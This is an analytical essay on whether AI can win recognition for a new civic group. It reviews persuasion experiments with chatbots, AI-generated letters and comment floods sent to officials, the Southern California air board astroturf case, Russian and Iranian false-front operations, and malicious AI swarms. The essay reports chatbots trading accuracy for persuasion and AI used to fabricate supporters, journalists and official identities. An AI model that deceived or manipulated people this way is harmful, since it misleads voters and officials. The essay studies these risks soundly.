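*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, is the largest of these projects and was published in *Science* in December 2025. It reports three experiments with a combined sample of 76,977 UK adults, covering 19 large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) and 707 positions on political issues. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and then rated it again. The average conversation moved them 9.4 points toward that position. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people 6.1 points, and talking with the same model moved them 2.9 points more than the message did.

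The models persuaded people mainly by giving them facts, or what looked like facts. Models told to focus on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective than that basic instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added only about half a point.

The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the second model rated highest. This method added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that freely available models achieved without it. It also made a fairly small model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, so a group like the twelve would not need the most advanced AI to campaign well.

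Chatbots became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When a later version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate dropped from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points, and those who had disagreed at the start by 26.1, but 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive, since telling a model to make things up did not increase its effect. A chatbot that has to produce dozens of facts may run out of true ones. Such errors would be dangerous for the twelve, because their main asset is a reputation for competence and one invented figure about the reservoir could damage it.

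### Three elections and a ballot measure

Preferring a candidate is closer to recognition than agreeing with a policy, because votes decide who holds an office. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025) randomly assigned people to chatbots that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. Participants rated their preference between the candidates on a 0-to-100 scale. The table shows the difference in ratings afterwards between people who had talked to opposing chatbots, so a single chatbot accounts for only part of each figure.

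| Election | Participants | Gap (points) | Gap when chatbots avoided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect" but still substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign ads.

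People moved much further on a less familiar question, a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, which about 500 people in Massachusetts discussed with a chatbot. Among those without strong opinions, people whose chatbot argued for the measure ended up 22.7 points more favorable than people whose chatbot argued against it. Strong opponents moved 14.8 points toward the measure, compared with a control group, and strong supporters moved 5.6 points away from it. Most residents would have no settled opinion of the twelve either, so they would be easier to win over. But a chatbot working for the council could turn them against the twelve just as easily.

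More than a month after the American conversations, Lin and colleagues contacted participants again and estimated that about a third of each person's change in candidate preference remained. But in a direct comparison of people who had talked to opposing chatbots, the remaining difference in preference was small enough to be due to chance, which weakens the evidence for a lasting effect. In the UK experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

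A referee raised two further doubts in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025). People who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments, and the researchers had not checked whether anyone behaved differently afterwards.

### Newer models against human experts

Some of this persuasive power is recent. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that a chatbot using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. Chen, Kalla and Le's *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer models were more persuasive than the videos. Conversations raised the share of Americans who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with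 13.5 for a video. Telling GPT-4.1 to rely on information made it less persuasive, so the advantage of facts may depend on the model.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. These included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and canvassers from a fundraising firm who had typically had about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The AI and the humans all argued by text message, and the people they tried to persuade were not told which they were talking to.

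| Persuader | Immediate shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

AI's advantage came mostly from speed and volume. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, the coached debaters did as well as it did. Listeners also seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

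The researchers contacted listeners again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A chatbot campaign would therefore help most in the last days before a vote. It would help much less with governing, since the twelve would need residents to keep their taps off all summer, and perhaps the next summer too.

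Political campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange texts with voters, but none of these experiments measured its effect in a real campaign, where people hear from several sides. If the council's supporters had an equally good chatbot, much of the effect might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models would then have leverage over both sides, because they can decide which positions their models argue for.

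### Signatures and donations

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) partly answers the referee's doubt about behavior. In its experiments, AI urged UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A signature counted only if people gave their name and email address on a separate website. People who heard the case for a petition were more likely to sign than people who had discussed a neutral topic, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 points in another.

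The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, arguing from information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but produced fewer signatures than any other strategy. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. A chatbot could therefore get the twelve's admirers to sign something without winning over many of their critics.

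These experiments also come closest to measuring support for a group, because each petition had a sponsoring organization. Support for the sponsor rose by 0.18 standard deviations in the second experiment, about as much as a polite script improved drivers' satisfaction with the police in Queensland. People were 6.1 percentage points more likely to give their charity earnings to the sponsor than to an alternative. These results show goodwill, but a person can give to a campaign group without thinking it has the right to tell her what to do.

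AI can also raise money for an organization that people already trust. In the last experiment with the canvassers, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Because the charity had been well known for decades, this is much weaker evidence that AI can make people trust a new organization. When the researchers offered people another £1 several months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

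### How much the speaker matters

People seem to find an argument just as convincing when they know that AI wrote it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave people messages about public policies that were labeled as written by AI, labeled as written by a human, or unlabeled. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it, the labels had no significant effect on persuasion or on how accurate people thought the message was.

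Doubts about a speaker's motives have more effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased. An established name can also help. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) covers work in which people liked vaccination messages less when the label credited AI rather than an authority such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

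Using AI can also harm the reputation of the group behind it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with wanted to discuss an issue they cared about. Some read that they would talk to a human, others to a chatbot. People rated the organization worse when it used a chatbot, by 0.55 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.48 in the UK. They also found the approach less acceptable, but were no less willing to take part.

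This result and the petition experiments, where talking to AI made people think better of the sponsor, could both hold in the same city, though they seem to conflict. Participants in the petition experiments had heard the case for the cause, and the researchers compared them with people who had talked to AI about something else. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's participants had only read about a chatbot and knew that its owner disagreed with them. Residents who talked to the twelve's chatbot might come away friendlier, while a larger number who only heard about it from the council might think less of the twelve for using it.

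### Agreeing with a rule and accepting a ruler

All these studies measured people's opinions of policies, candidates or organizations, or small actions to support them. None tested whether AI can persuade people to obey a group that has no recognized authority.

If the twelve's chatbot convinced a gardener that a watering ban was sensible, she would probably stop watering, but she would be taking their advice without accepting their right to decide. A group that relied on persuasion alone would have to persuade people again for every new rule, and again whenever the effects wore off.

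Officials, courts and banks also decide partly on grounds that a conversation can't change, such as whether the twelve have the legal power to impose a ban.

Persuasion could still bring the twelve recognition indirectly, by helping them win an election. Suppose 150,000 people voted in the city and a tenth of them talked to the twelve's chatbot shortly beforehand. In the American experiment, people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were about 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than people who had talked to the pro-Trump one. An effect of that size would amount to about 450 votes, and the Canadian effects, of 8 to 10 points, to between 1,200 and 1,500. That could decide a close race but wouldn't be enough to elect an unpopular candidate. If the twelve won, the election would give them authority over all residents, including those who had never talked to the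 chatbot and those whose enthusiasm had faded.

### Persuasion and displays of strength

Rulers use propaganda to look strong as well as to change people's minds. Two studies of state propaganda help to separate these effects.

Maja Adena and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared places with better and worse radio reception. While the Weimar government controlled political radio, support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could receive the broadcasts. After Hitler became Chancellor in January 1933, he took control of the radio, and by the March election the effect had reversed. Nazi broadcasts later led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities. Antisemitic propaganda worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired where there had been little.

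The broadcasts' effect thus depended heavily on what listeners already believed. In the AI experiments, signatures also came mostly from existing supporters, but opinions often moved most among people who disagreed. One possible reason is that a chatbot, unlike a broadcast, can answer a skeptic's objections. A view on tuition fees is also probably much easier to change than a hatred that people have grown up with. It also matters that Hitler gained control of the radio through his office, rather than gaining office through control of the radio.

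Haifeng Huang (2015), in *Propaganda as Signaling*, surveyed Chinese university students, who have to take courses in official ideology. Students with more exposure to this teaching were no more satisfied with China's system of government, but they were more likely to think the state was strong enough to keep order and less willing to take part in dissent. Huang argues that a government shows its resources and control by imposing its message on everyone, even if few people believe it. In the coordination game among officials, this would raise each person's estimate of the government's chances without changing anyone's view of its right to rule. Because the evidence is from a survey, other differences between the students could explain part of the pattern.

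If Huang is right, AI may make propaganda less useful to a new group that wants to look strong. A display is convincing only if a weak group could not have produced it, and a dozen people with rented software can now send a million messages. Unless they were willing to fake the evidence, they would need to show something AI can't easily produce, such as a full town square or a police chief willing to enforce their rules.

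## Fabricated supporters and fabricated credentials

A group that wants officials to take it seriously usually tries to show them how many people support it. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that protesters influence people in power by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. They behave respectably, make one clear demand, turn out in large crowds and show that they will keep coming back. An official who sees this may conclude that he could lose votes by ignoring the protesters. Tilly thought these displays were performances, more appearance than reality, so protesters had reason to exaggerate them long before AI.

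### How politicians respond to a crowd

In *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) tested Tilly's idea on 269 Belgian politicians, including members of parliament, ministers and party leaders. Each watched two invented television news reports about a march in Brussels for a clearer and more humane asylum procedure. The researchers randomly varied whether the crowd numbered about 500 or more than 5,000, whether the marchers had one message or several, whether they stayed calm or broke shop windows, and whether they had planned another march. The table shows how much each display raised the politicians' answers on scales from 0 to 10.

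| Display | Importance of the issue | Agreement with the marchers | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Unity | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Worthiness | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Commitment | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

All the effects of numbers and unity were statistically significant, and so was the effect of worthiness on agreement. The other effects could be due to chance. A crowd ten times as large raised politicians' willingness to act by less than half a point. Their existing views mattered far more. The predicted agreement score was 8.6 for the politicians most sympathetic to asylum seekers and 2.4 for the least sympathetic. A march with all four displays scored only about 1.1 points higher than a march with none. But Wouters and Walgrave found no sign that the displays worked better on left-wing politicians than on right-wing ones.

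The politicians reacted to fictional marches and reported only what they might do. Size also seems to matter less in some settings. In *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests*, which covered 1,003 local politicians, peaceful protests prompted the most responsive reactions, while large protests mainly influenced party agendas.

### Letters to state legislators

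A street crowd of 5,000 people is hard to fake, but 5,000 letters are much easier. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether politicians would notice fake letters. Their students wrote letters taking left-wing and right-wing positions on six issues, including gun control, taxes and policing. GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, used these letters as examples and produced hundreds more. The researchers sent 32,398 emails in all to state legislators across the United States. *Probably needs to be a law* (The Inter-Mountain, 2023) gives the number of legislators as 7,132.

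*Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) reports that legislators answered 17.3% of the letters by students and 15.4% of those by GPT-3. The difference was statistically significant but small, and on gun control and health policy there was almost none. The experiment shows that staff rarely screened out the AI's letters. But a reply is weak evidence of influence, since many offices try to answer everyone, so the results don't show that the letters changed anybody's vote.

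Some recipients noticed that letters were fake. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Kreps and Kriner report that one letter in their study came from a "Rebecca Johnson" who called herself a single father. Legislators with very small districts said they could spot a fake from the name alone.

The experiment is now mostly of historical interest, because current models are several generations ahead of GPT-3 and can out-argue professional canvassers. They can also word every letter differently, which removes the repetition that exposed an earlier flood of fake comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on its plan to change the rules on net neutrality, which stop internet providers from favoring some websites over others. An organized campaign against net neutrality generated more than 8 million of the comments, and one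 college student who supported net neutrality generated 7 million. Only 6% of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of the total, so the manipulation was easy to detect.

In recent cases, the dispute has been more about whether the people named on the letters had agreed to send them than about who wrote them.

### The Southern California air board

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent almost two years preparing rules to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. Manufacturers would have paid a fee on each gas appliance, and electric models were to reach 30% of sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. On June 6, 2025, its board rejected them 7 to 5.

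Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 comments against the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which reprints a Los Angeles Times investigation, traces the comments to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid for the campaign.

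The district's staff grew suspicious of the comments. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one email thanked the executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several messages under different people's names came from the same CiviClick address. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and got five answers. Two confirmed that they had sent a comment, and three knew nothing about the comments sent in their names.

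Five replies are too few to show how many of the comments were fake. Even if those five people were a random sample, the share of named senders who knew nothing about their letters could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, or roughly 3,000 to 19,000 letters. They also may not have been typical, since people who find their names on letters they never wrote have more reason to reply. The district said it could not draw a definite conclusion.

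CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has denied that the company used AI in this campaign, but confirms that it offers clients AI tools for personalizing messages. He says the company contacted more than half a million people in the region. If so, about 4% of them would have had to agree to send a comment, which is not absurd for people already on a list of likely supporters. A Sierra Club campaigner told Takemura that he was highly skeptical of the denial. It would make little difference to the three people who had never heard of their letters whether a person or a machine had written them.

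It is also unclear whether the comments decided the vote. Klink said they "made a massive difference in turning the tide", but he said this in a sponsored article advertising the service he had used. People inside the agency also thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. But there were other reasons to vote no. In the weeks before the meeting, US Attorney Bill Essayli warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. A federal appeals court had already struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. Almost 40 local governments and about 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, though Takemura reports that the gas company and its allies had encouraged mayors to object and had spread misleading information. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online. Some supported the rules, and many of the opponents were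 worried about the cost of new appliances.

If one member had changed sides, the vote would have been tied, so even a small influence could have been decisive. The legal threat and the mayors' letters could also have been decisive, and nothing in the public record separates their effects.

In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. Astroturfing is organized activity that looks like spontaneous support from many independent people. When Takemura reported on the case after the board's March meeting, nobody had opened a formal investigation. The board had sent the rules back to a committee without setting a date to reconsider them, so the opponents had what they wanted for the time being, regardless of who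 had written the letters.

The officials' request also covered a campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a business-backed group used a platform called Speak4 to send emails about air pollution rules. The San Francisco Chronicle found that at least ten of the emails used people's names without their consent. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails about a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named as senders had never sent them.

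### What 20,000 letters are worth as evidence

An official can still learn something from a pile of letters by asking how likely it would be to arrive in each of the situations she is trying to tell apart. Suppose a board member thinks wide and narrow opposition to a rule are equally likely. When letters take effort to write, 20,000 of them might have an 80% chance of arriving if opposition is wide but only a 5% chance if it is narrow. The letters are then 16 times as likely under wide opposition, so even odds become 16 to 1, a probability of 16/17, or about 94%.

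Now suppose that anybody with a modest budget can produce 20,000 different letters, so that the chance of receiving them if opposition is narrow rises to 60%. The ratio falls to 80/60, or about 1.33, and the board member should put the probability of wide opposition at only 57%, so she learns very little from the same letters.

| | Chance of 20,000 letters if opposition is wide | Chance if opposition is narrow | Probability of wide opposition if they arrive | Probability if they don't |
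|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters are costly | 80% | 5% | 94% | 17% |
| Letters are cheap | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |

These percentages are invented, but the pattern would hold for many others. The last column shows that an empty mailbox also becomes less informative. It used to suggest that few people objected, because letters were hard to produce, but once they are easy to produce it might only mean that nobody has paid for a campaign.

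Checking with the senders can restore much of the letters' value as evidence. Suppose staff telephone a random sample of them and most confirm that they wrote. If that result is 12 times as likely when opposition is widespread as when it is not, the combined ratio is 1.33 × 12, or 16, and the probability returns to 94%. The air district tried this, but 167 of the 172 people it contacted did not answer.

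All this assumes the board member knows that letters have become easy to produce. If she doesn't, she will still treat them as strong evidence and believe that opposition is very probably wide. Fabricated support is therefore most useful to a group while officials still judge letters by the effort they used to take. Suppose the twelve sent the council 20,000 fabricated letters in favor of their watering ban. The letters might work once, but if the fabrication were exposed, the council would probably discount the next 20,000 even if residents had written every one.

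### Discounted letters and identity checks

Kreps and Kriner advised legislators in 2023 to rely more on polls and town meetings and to give less weight to the volume of mail. Some evidence suggests that offices already do the latter. Neblo told Congress in *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (2025) that digital messages that take little effort to send can seem less authentic or less important to congressional staff. The research he cites dates from 2021 or earlier, so staff began giving these messages less weight before most people could have AI write their letters. Staff do say that personalized messages from constituents influence their work, but AI can now imitate a personal touch, and staff may come to give those messages less weight too.

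The air district has considered what Nastri called a more "aggressive" way to verify the disputed comments, and a secure portal for future ones. A portal that confirmed who was writing would stop campaigns from using strangers' names, but they could still persuade real people to click to send a letter somebody else had written. CiviClick says this is what it did, and many people would consider it ordinary campaigning.

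Identity checks would also make it harder for real people to write. Neblo surveyed 1,001 American adults in 2025. Of those who hadn't contacted their representatives in Congress, more than 47% said doing so was too difficult or took too long. More than 40% thought members of Congress did not care about their concerns. He estimates that about one American in seven contacts a member in a year. A login or identity check would probably reduce that number. Suspicion about AI-written letters might also discourage people. In *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025) plan an experiment on whether people become less willing to write to politicians once they know that AI can produce such letters.

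These harms will probably fall most heavily on people who have no other way to reach officials. If letters no longer count, a gas company can send a lobbyist and a mayor can telephone. The two people who confirmed their comments to the air district had only those comments, and anyone who dismissed the whole batch would have ignored them too. A new group with honest supporters could also be doubted. If the twelve collected 20,000 real letters in favor of the watering ban, the council might suspect that the group's software had written them, and its skill with AI would make that suspicion more plausible.

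They could answer it with the methods Kreps and Kriner recommend. An independent firm could poll a random sample of residents, and a town meeting would show who was willing to spend an evening at one. Both are slower than sending letters. In Neblo's survey, people rated town halls the most effective of eight ways to engage with Congress. Only 21% thought an AI chatbot on a member's website would be effective.

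### Invented experts and institutions

A group can also fabricate credentials by claiming to be an institute, a newspaper or a government office. OpenAI's October 2026 report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that did this. OpenAI found them because the operators used ChatGPT, and it banned their accounts.

The Russian operation ran a Social Research Center, presented as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators appeared to control it through an invented person. They hired people in the region who seem to have done their research in good faith, without knowing whom they worked for. Much of what the center published was written by these employees rather than by AI. The operators also used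 ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents. Their false claims were meant mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation, and at least some spread widely enough for fact-checkers and officials to deny them.

Their most successful deception used the name of an existing office. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru. They tricked some schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. OpenAI seems to have considered this the widest-reaching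 influence operation it had found.

The Peruvian schools cooperated because they thought the request came from an office entitled to make it. In Weber's terms, the operators used that office's legal-rational authority and gained none of their own. A head teacher who learned who was really writing would have had no reason to comply with the next request. Impersonation can therefore get people to carry out an order, but it cannot give a newcomer standing, because those who obey are recognizing somebody else's authority.

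The Iranian operators made up seven journalists and offered their articles to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names, published or republished in about a dozen mostly small or midsize outlets. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled a few years ago to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. AI seems to have helped, since an editor who has never met a freelancer judges mostly by the writing. The Middle East Monitor has since taken down its pages for the invented authors.

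Other parts of both operations achieved much less. The Iranian operators' batches of social media comments got few likes, views or replies. The Russian operators sometimes took credit, in reports to their superiors, for events they had nothing to do with, so their own accounts of success are unreliable. Separately, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. Its website contained copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that was flattering to Russia. Even so, the institute seems to have reached relatively small audiences.

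The false stories and articles that spread most widely went through outlets that already had readers. OpenAI measured how widely the material spread, not whether anybody believed it. It also said the two operations in its October report closely resembled complex operations from before AI, though AI had made some of the work easier. The operators still needed researchers in Latin America and editors willing to publish their material.

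### AI swarms

Some researchers expect AI to imitate whole communities. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities, coordinate toward shared goals, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms.

They are most concerned about what they call synthetic consensus. People often adjust their opinions to what others around them seem to think, and they are right to give more weight to a thousand people who reached a view separately than to one person who repeats it a thousand times. A swarm could make one operator look like a thousand independent people from different political camps. Each reader would then make the board member's mistake about the letters, by treating evidence that took little effort to produce as if it had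 taken a lot.

The paper presents these harms as conditional, and its main historical example was a weak campaign. In Russia's operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues point to the limits of running campaigns by hand, which AI could remove. But more speed and volume would not necessarily help if the messages still reached mostly the same few users.

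Swarms of this kind remain largely a prediction. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect people and AI to work together first, with people supplying local knowledge and credibility, much as the Russian center's employees did. Their paper is about Africa, where an estimated 36% of people used the internet in 2025 and radio was the most widely used source of news. A false consensus online would not reach most of the public there, but it could reach journalists, civil servants and politicians, who might mistake it for national opinion. A group that needs recognition from officials might only have to deceive that minority.

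An experiment on Reddit, a discussion website, gives some reason to doubt that easily produced signs of approval have much effect on people. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave users small public awards from an account that either looked human or called itself a bot. Each award came with a short message that praised the user's logic, empathy or integrity, or explained that the user had won a lottery. The study covered 2,442 posts and comments, including a comparison group that received nothing.

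The awards did not make people post more over the next 12 hours, and users who won a bot's lottery posted less than the comparison group. People were more likely to send a thank-you message to the account they took for a human, which suggests that people respond more warmly to a bot when they don't know it is one.

This is only indirect evidence about swarms. The researchers avoided political topics and did not try to change anyone's opinion. They also made many comparisons without correcting for the number, so the lottery result may be a fluke. Reddit had recently changed its award system, which could explain why an earlier study found that awards encouraged people to post. Oda and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to AI that holds realistic conversations, which the persuasion experiments found can change opinions considerably.

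Swarms could also harm new groups that never use them. Schroeder and colleagues suggest in a 2025 paper that if AI posts fill people's feeds, both users and ranking algorithms may fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. Professional news organizations might regain some trust for the same reason. These conditions would favor a century-old city council over the twelve, who have been known for only a year and would find it harder to convince strangers that their supporters were real.

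## Records of new organizations: survival, age and acceptance by markets

The council's age could help it beyond making its name familiar. Among companies listed on US stock markets between 1978 and 2009, a 25-year-old company had up to a 35% lower risk of failing or disappearing in a takeover than a 5-year-old one. Sociologists call the tendency of new organizations to fail more often than older ones the liability of newness. They have tested for it in unions, newspapers, charities and small businesses, and some of their records also show whether new organizations last longer once outsiders have endorsed them.

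### Roles, strangers and customers

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe coined the term "liability of newness" in 1965. In that chapter, reprinted as *Social structure and organizations* (Stinchcombe, 2000), he defines an organization as a set of stable social relations that people create deliberately to keep pursuing a specific goal. A new organization has to build these relations, while its older competitors already have them.

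Schoonhoven (2025), in *liability of newness*, explains why he expected so many new organizations to fail. Their members have to learn new roles and sometimes invent them. In an old firm, a departing accountant can tell her successor which department always sends its figures late. The first accountant in a new firm has to find this out for herself, and she must first persuade her colleagues that sending her figures is part of their job. Settling who does what takes time and causes quarrels. Members are also strangers who don't yet know whether they can rely on one another, and this problem is worse in places where people put duties to family and friends far above duties to anyone else. Finally, the customers and suppliers that a new organization needs usually have long-standing ties with others.

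AI could remove much of the difficulty of settling who does what. The twelve can write down what an agent should do, test it overnight and make 50 copies, with no disputes over duties. A smaller staff also means fewer strangers who must learn to trust each other. Twelve people form 66 pairs of colleagues, compared with 44,850 in an office of 300. But the twelve now have to trust the company that supplies their AI model, which replaces some of the trust they would have needed in colleagues.

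AI does least about the missing ties to customers. An agent can find every possible customer in the region and write to all of them in an afternoon, but they will still have ten good years behind them with the old supplier.### Death rates that fall with age

John Freeman, Glenn Carroll and Michael Hannan tested Stinchcombe's idea in 1983 on American labor unions, semiconductor manufacturers and newspaper publishers in the San Francisco area. Death rates fell with age in all three groups. Among American national unions, whose records run from 1836 to 1985, the risks of disbanding, merging with another union and being absorbed by a larger one all fell steadily with age.

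A falling death rate doesn't prove that organizations become safer as they age. Suppose that of 100 new organizations, 50 are weak, with a 40% chance of dying in any year, and 50 are strong, with a 5% chance. In the first year 22.5% of them die. By the fifth year most of the weak ones have died, and the death rate among the survivors is 9.8%, although no organization has become safer. Older organizations also tend to be larger, so their size might protect them rather than their age.

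Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, took both problems seriously but thought most of the evidence supported a real effect of age. Hannan had allowed for unmeasured differences between organizations and still found that death rates fell with age. Small organizations do die more often, partly because they have more trouble raising capital, dealing with regulators and competing for employees. AI can help with regulatory paperwork and reduce the need for employees, but it is less clear that it makes investors more willing to back a tiny firm.

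Most of these studies used official registers, which miss ventures that close before registering. Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *"The liability of newness" revisited*, used a survey that had screened 31,845 American adults in 2005 to find people who were just starting to organize a business. The survey followed their ventures until as late as 2011. About half of the 1,030 ventures in the analysis closed. The closure rate was 3.1% a month at the beginning and 1.5% by the 40th month. Over a full year, a venture would have a 31% chance of closing at the first rate and a 17% chance at the second.

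The survey gives little support to Stinchcombe's point about strangers. Ventures whose owners had worked together before did not survive significantly better, and neither did those whose owners all came from one household. But only 8% of ventures had owners who had worked together, and more than half had a single owner, so this was a weak test. Ten years of experience in the same industry reduced the closure rate by about 20%, while experience as a manager or in starting other businesses made no detectable difference.

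### The liability of adolescence

For some new organizations, the risk of failure is fairly low at first, then rises, and later falls again. Researchers call this pattern the liability of adolescence. In *Age-dependence and Historical Effects on the Failure Rates of Worker Cooperatives* (Staber, 1989), cooperatives that started in Atlantic Canada between 1940 and 1987 were most likely to fail in their fifth year.

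The usual explanation for this delayed danger is a honeymoon period, which ends when founders have used up their initial stock of money and goodwill. Ruef (2002), in *Unpacking the Liability of Aging*, suggests another possible cause. New ventures often wait months or years before they hire employees or deliver their first product, and these steps can expose unnoticed weaknesses. If so, the dangerous period would come late even for a founder with plenty of money left.

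Yang and Aldrich found that the ventures they studied were in most danger at the very start. This suggests that the first months looked safe in some earlier studies only because the registers left out the earliest deaths. Missing records may not explain the pattern among the cooperatives, whose worst year came much later. Researchers on both sides accept that death rates usually fall in the long run, so they disagree mainly about the early period.

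Even so, the honeymoon is a reason not to read too much into a newcomer's first year. If the twelve are still popular a year after fixing the water mains, residents may have accepted them, or may still be grateful for the repairs that winter. A better test would be whether residents still support them after their first serious mistake.

### Endorsement by outsiders

*Organizational Legitimacy and the Liability of Newness* (Singh, Tucker and House, 1986) compared two explanations for why new organizations fail, using voluntary social service organizations in Toronto. One is that outsiders don't accept them, in which case endorsement should help them survive. The other is that their members haven't learned to work together, in which case changes inside the organization should matter more.

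Organizations were less likely to die once they had a listing in the community directory or a charitable registration number. Those that started with larger boards also died less often. Internal changes had no detectable relationship with survival, except for a change of chief executive, which was associated with a lower death rate. Singh and colleagues concluded that the evidence favored outside acceptance over internal coordination as an explanation for survival.

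Child care services in Toronto followed a similar pattern between 1971 and 1987. Those with ties to established institutions survived better, and their advantage grew as competition intensified. The advantage also depended on how legitimate the ties were, so a link to a body that nobody respected presumably helped less.

AI helps most with internal coordination, which seems to have mattered less in Toronto than outside recognition. The twelve could run their office perfectly and still have no charity number or similar recognition. They could also recruit respected residents to a board, but each resident would have to decide whether to be publicly associated with the group.

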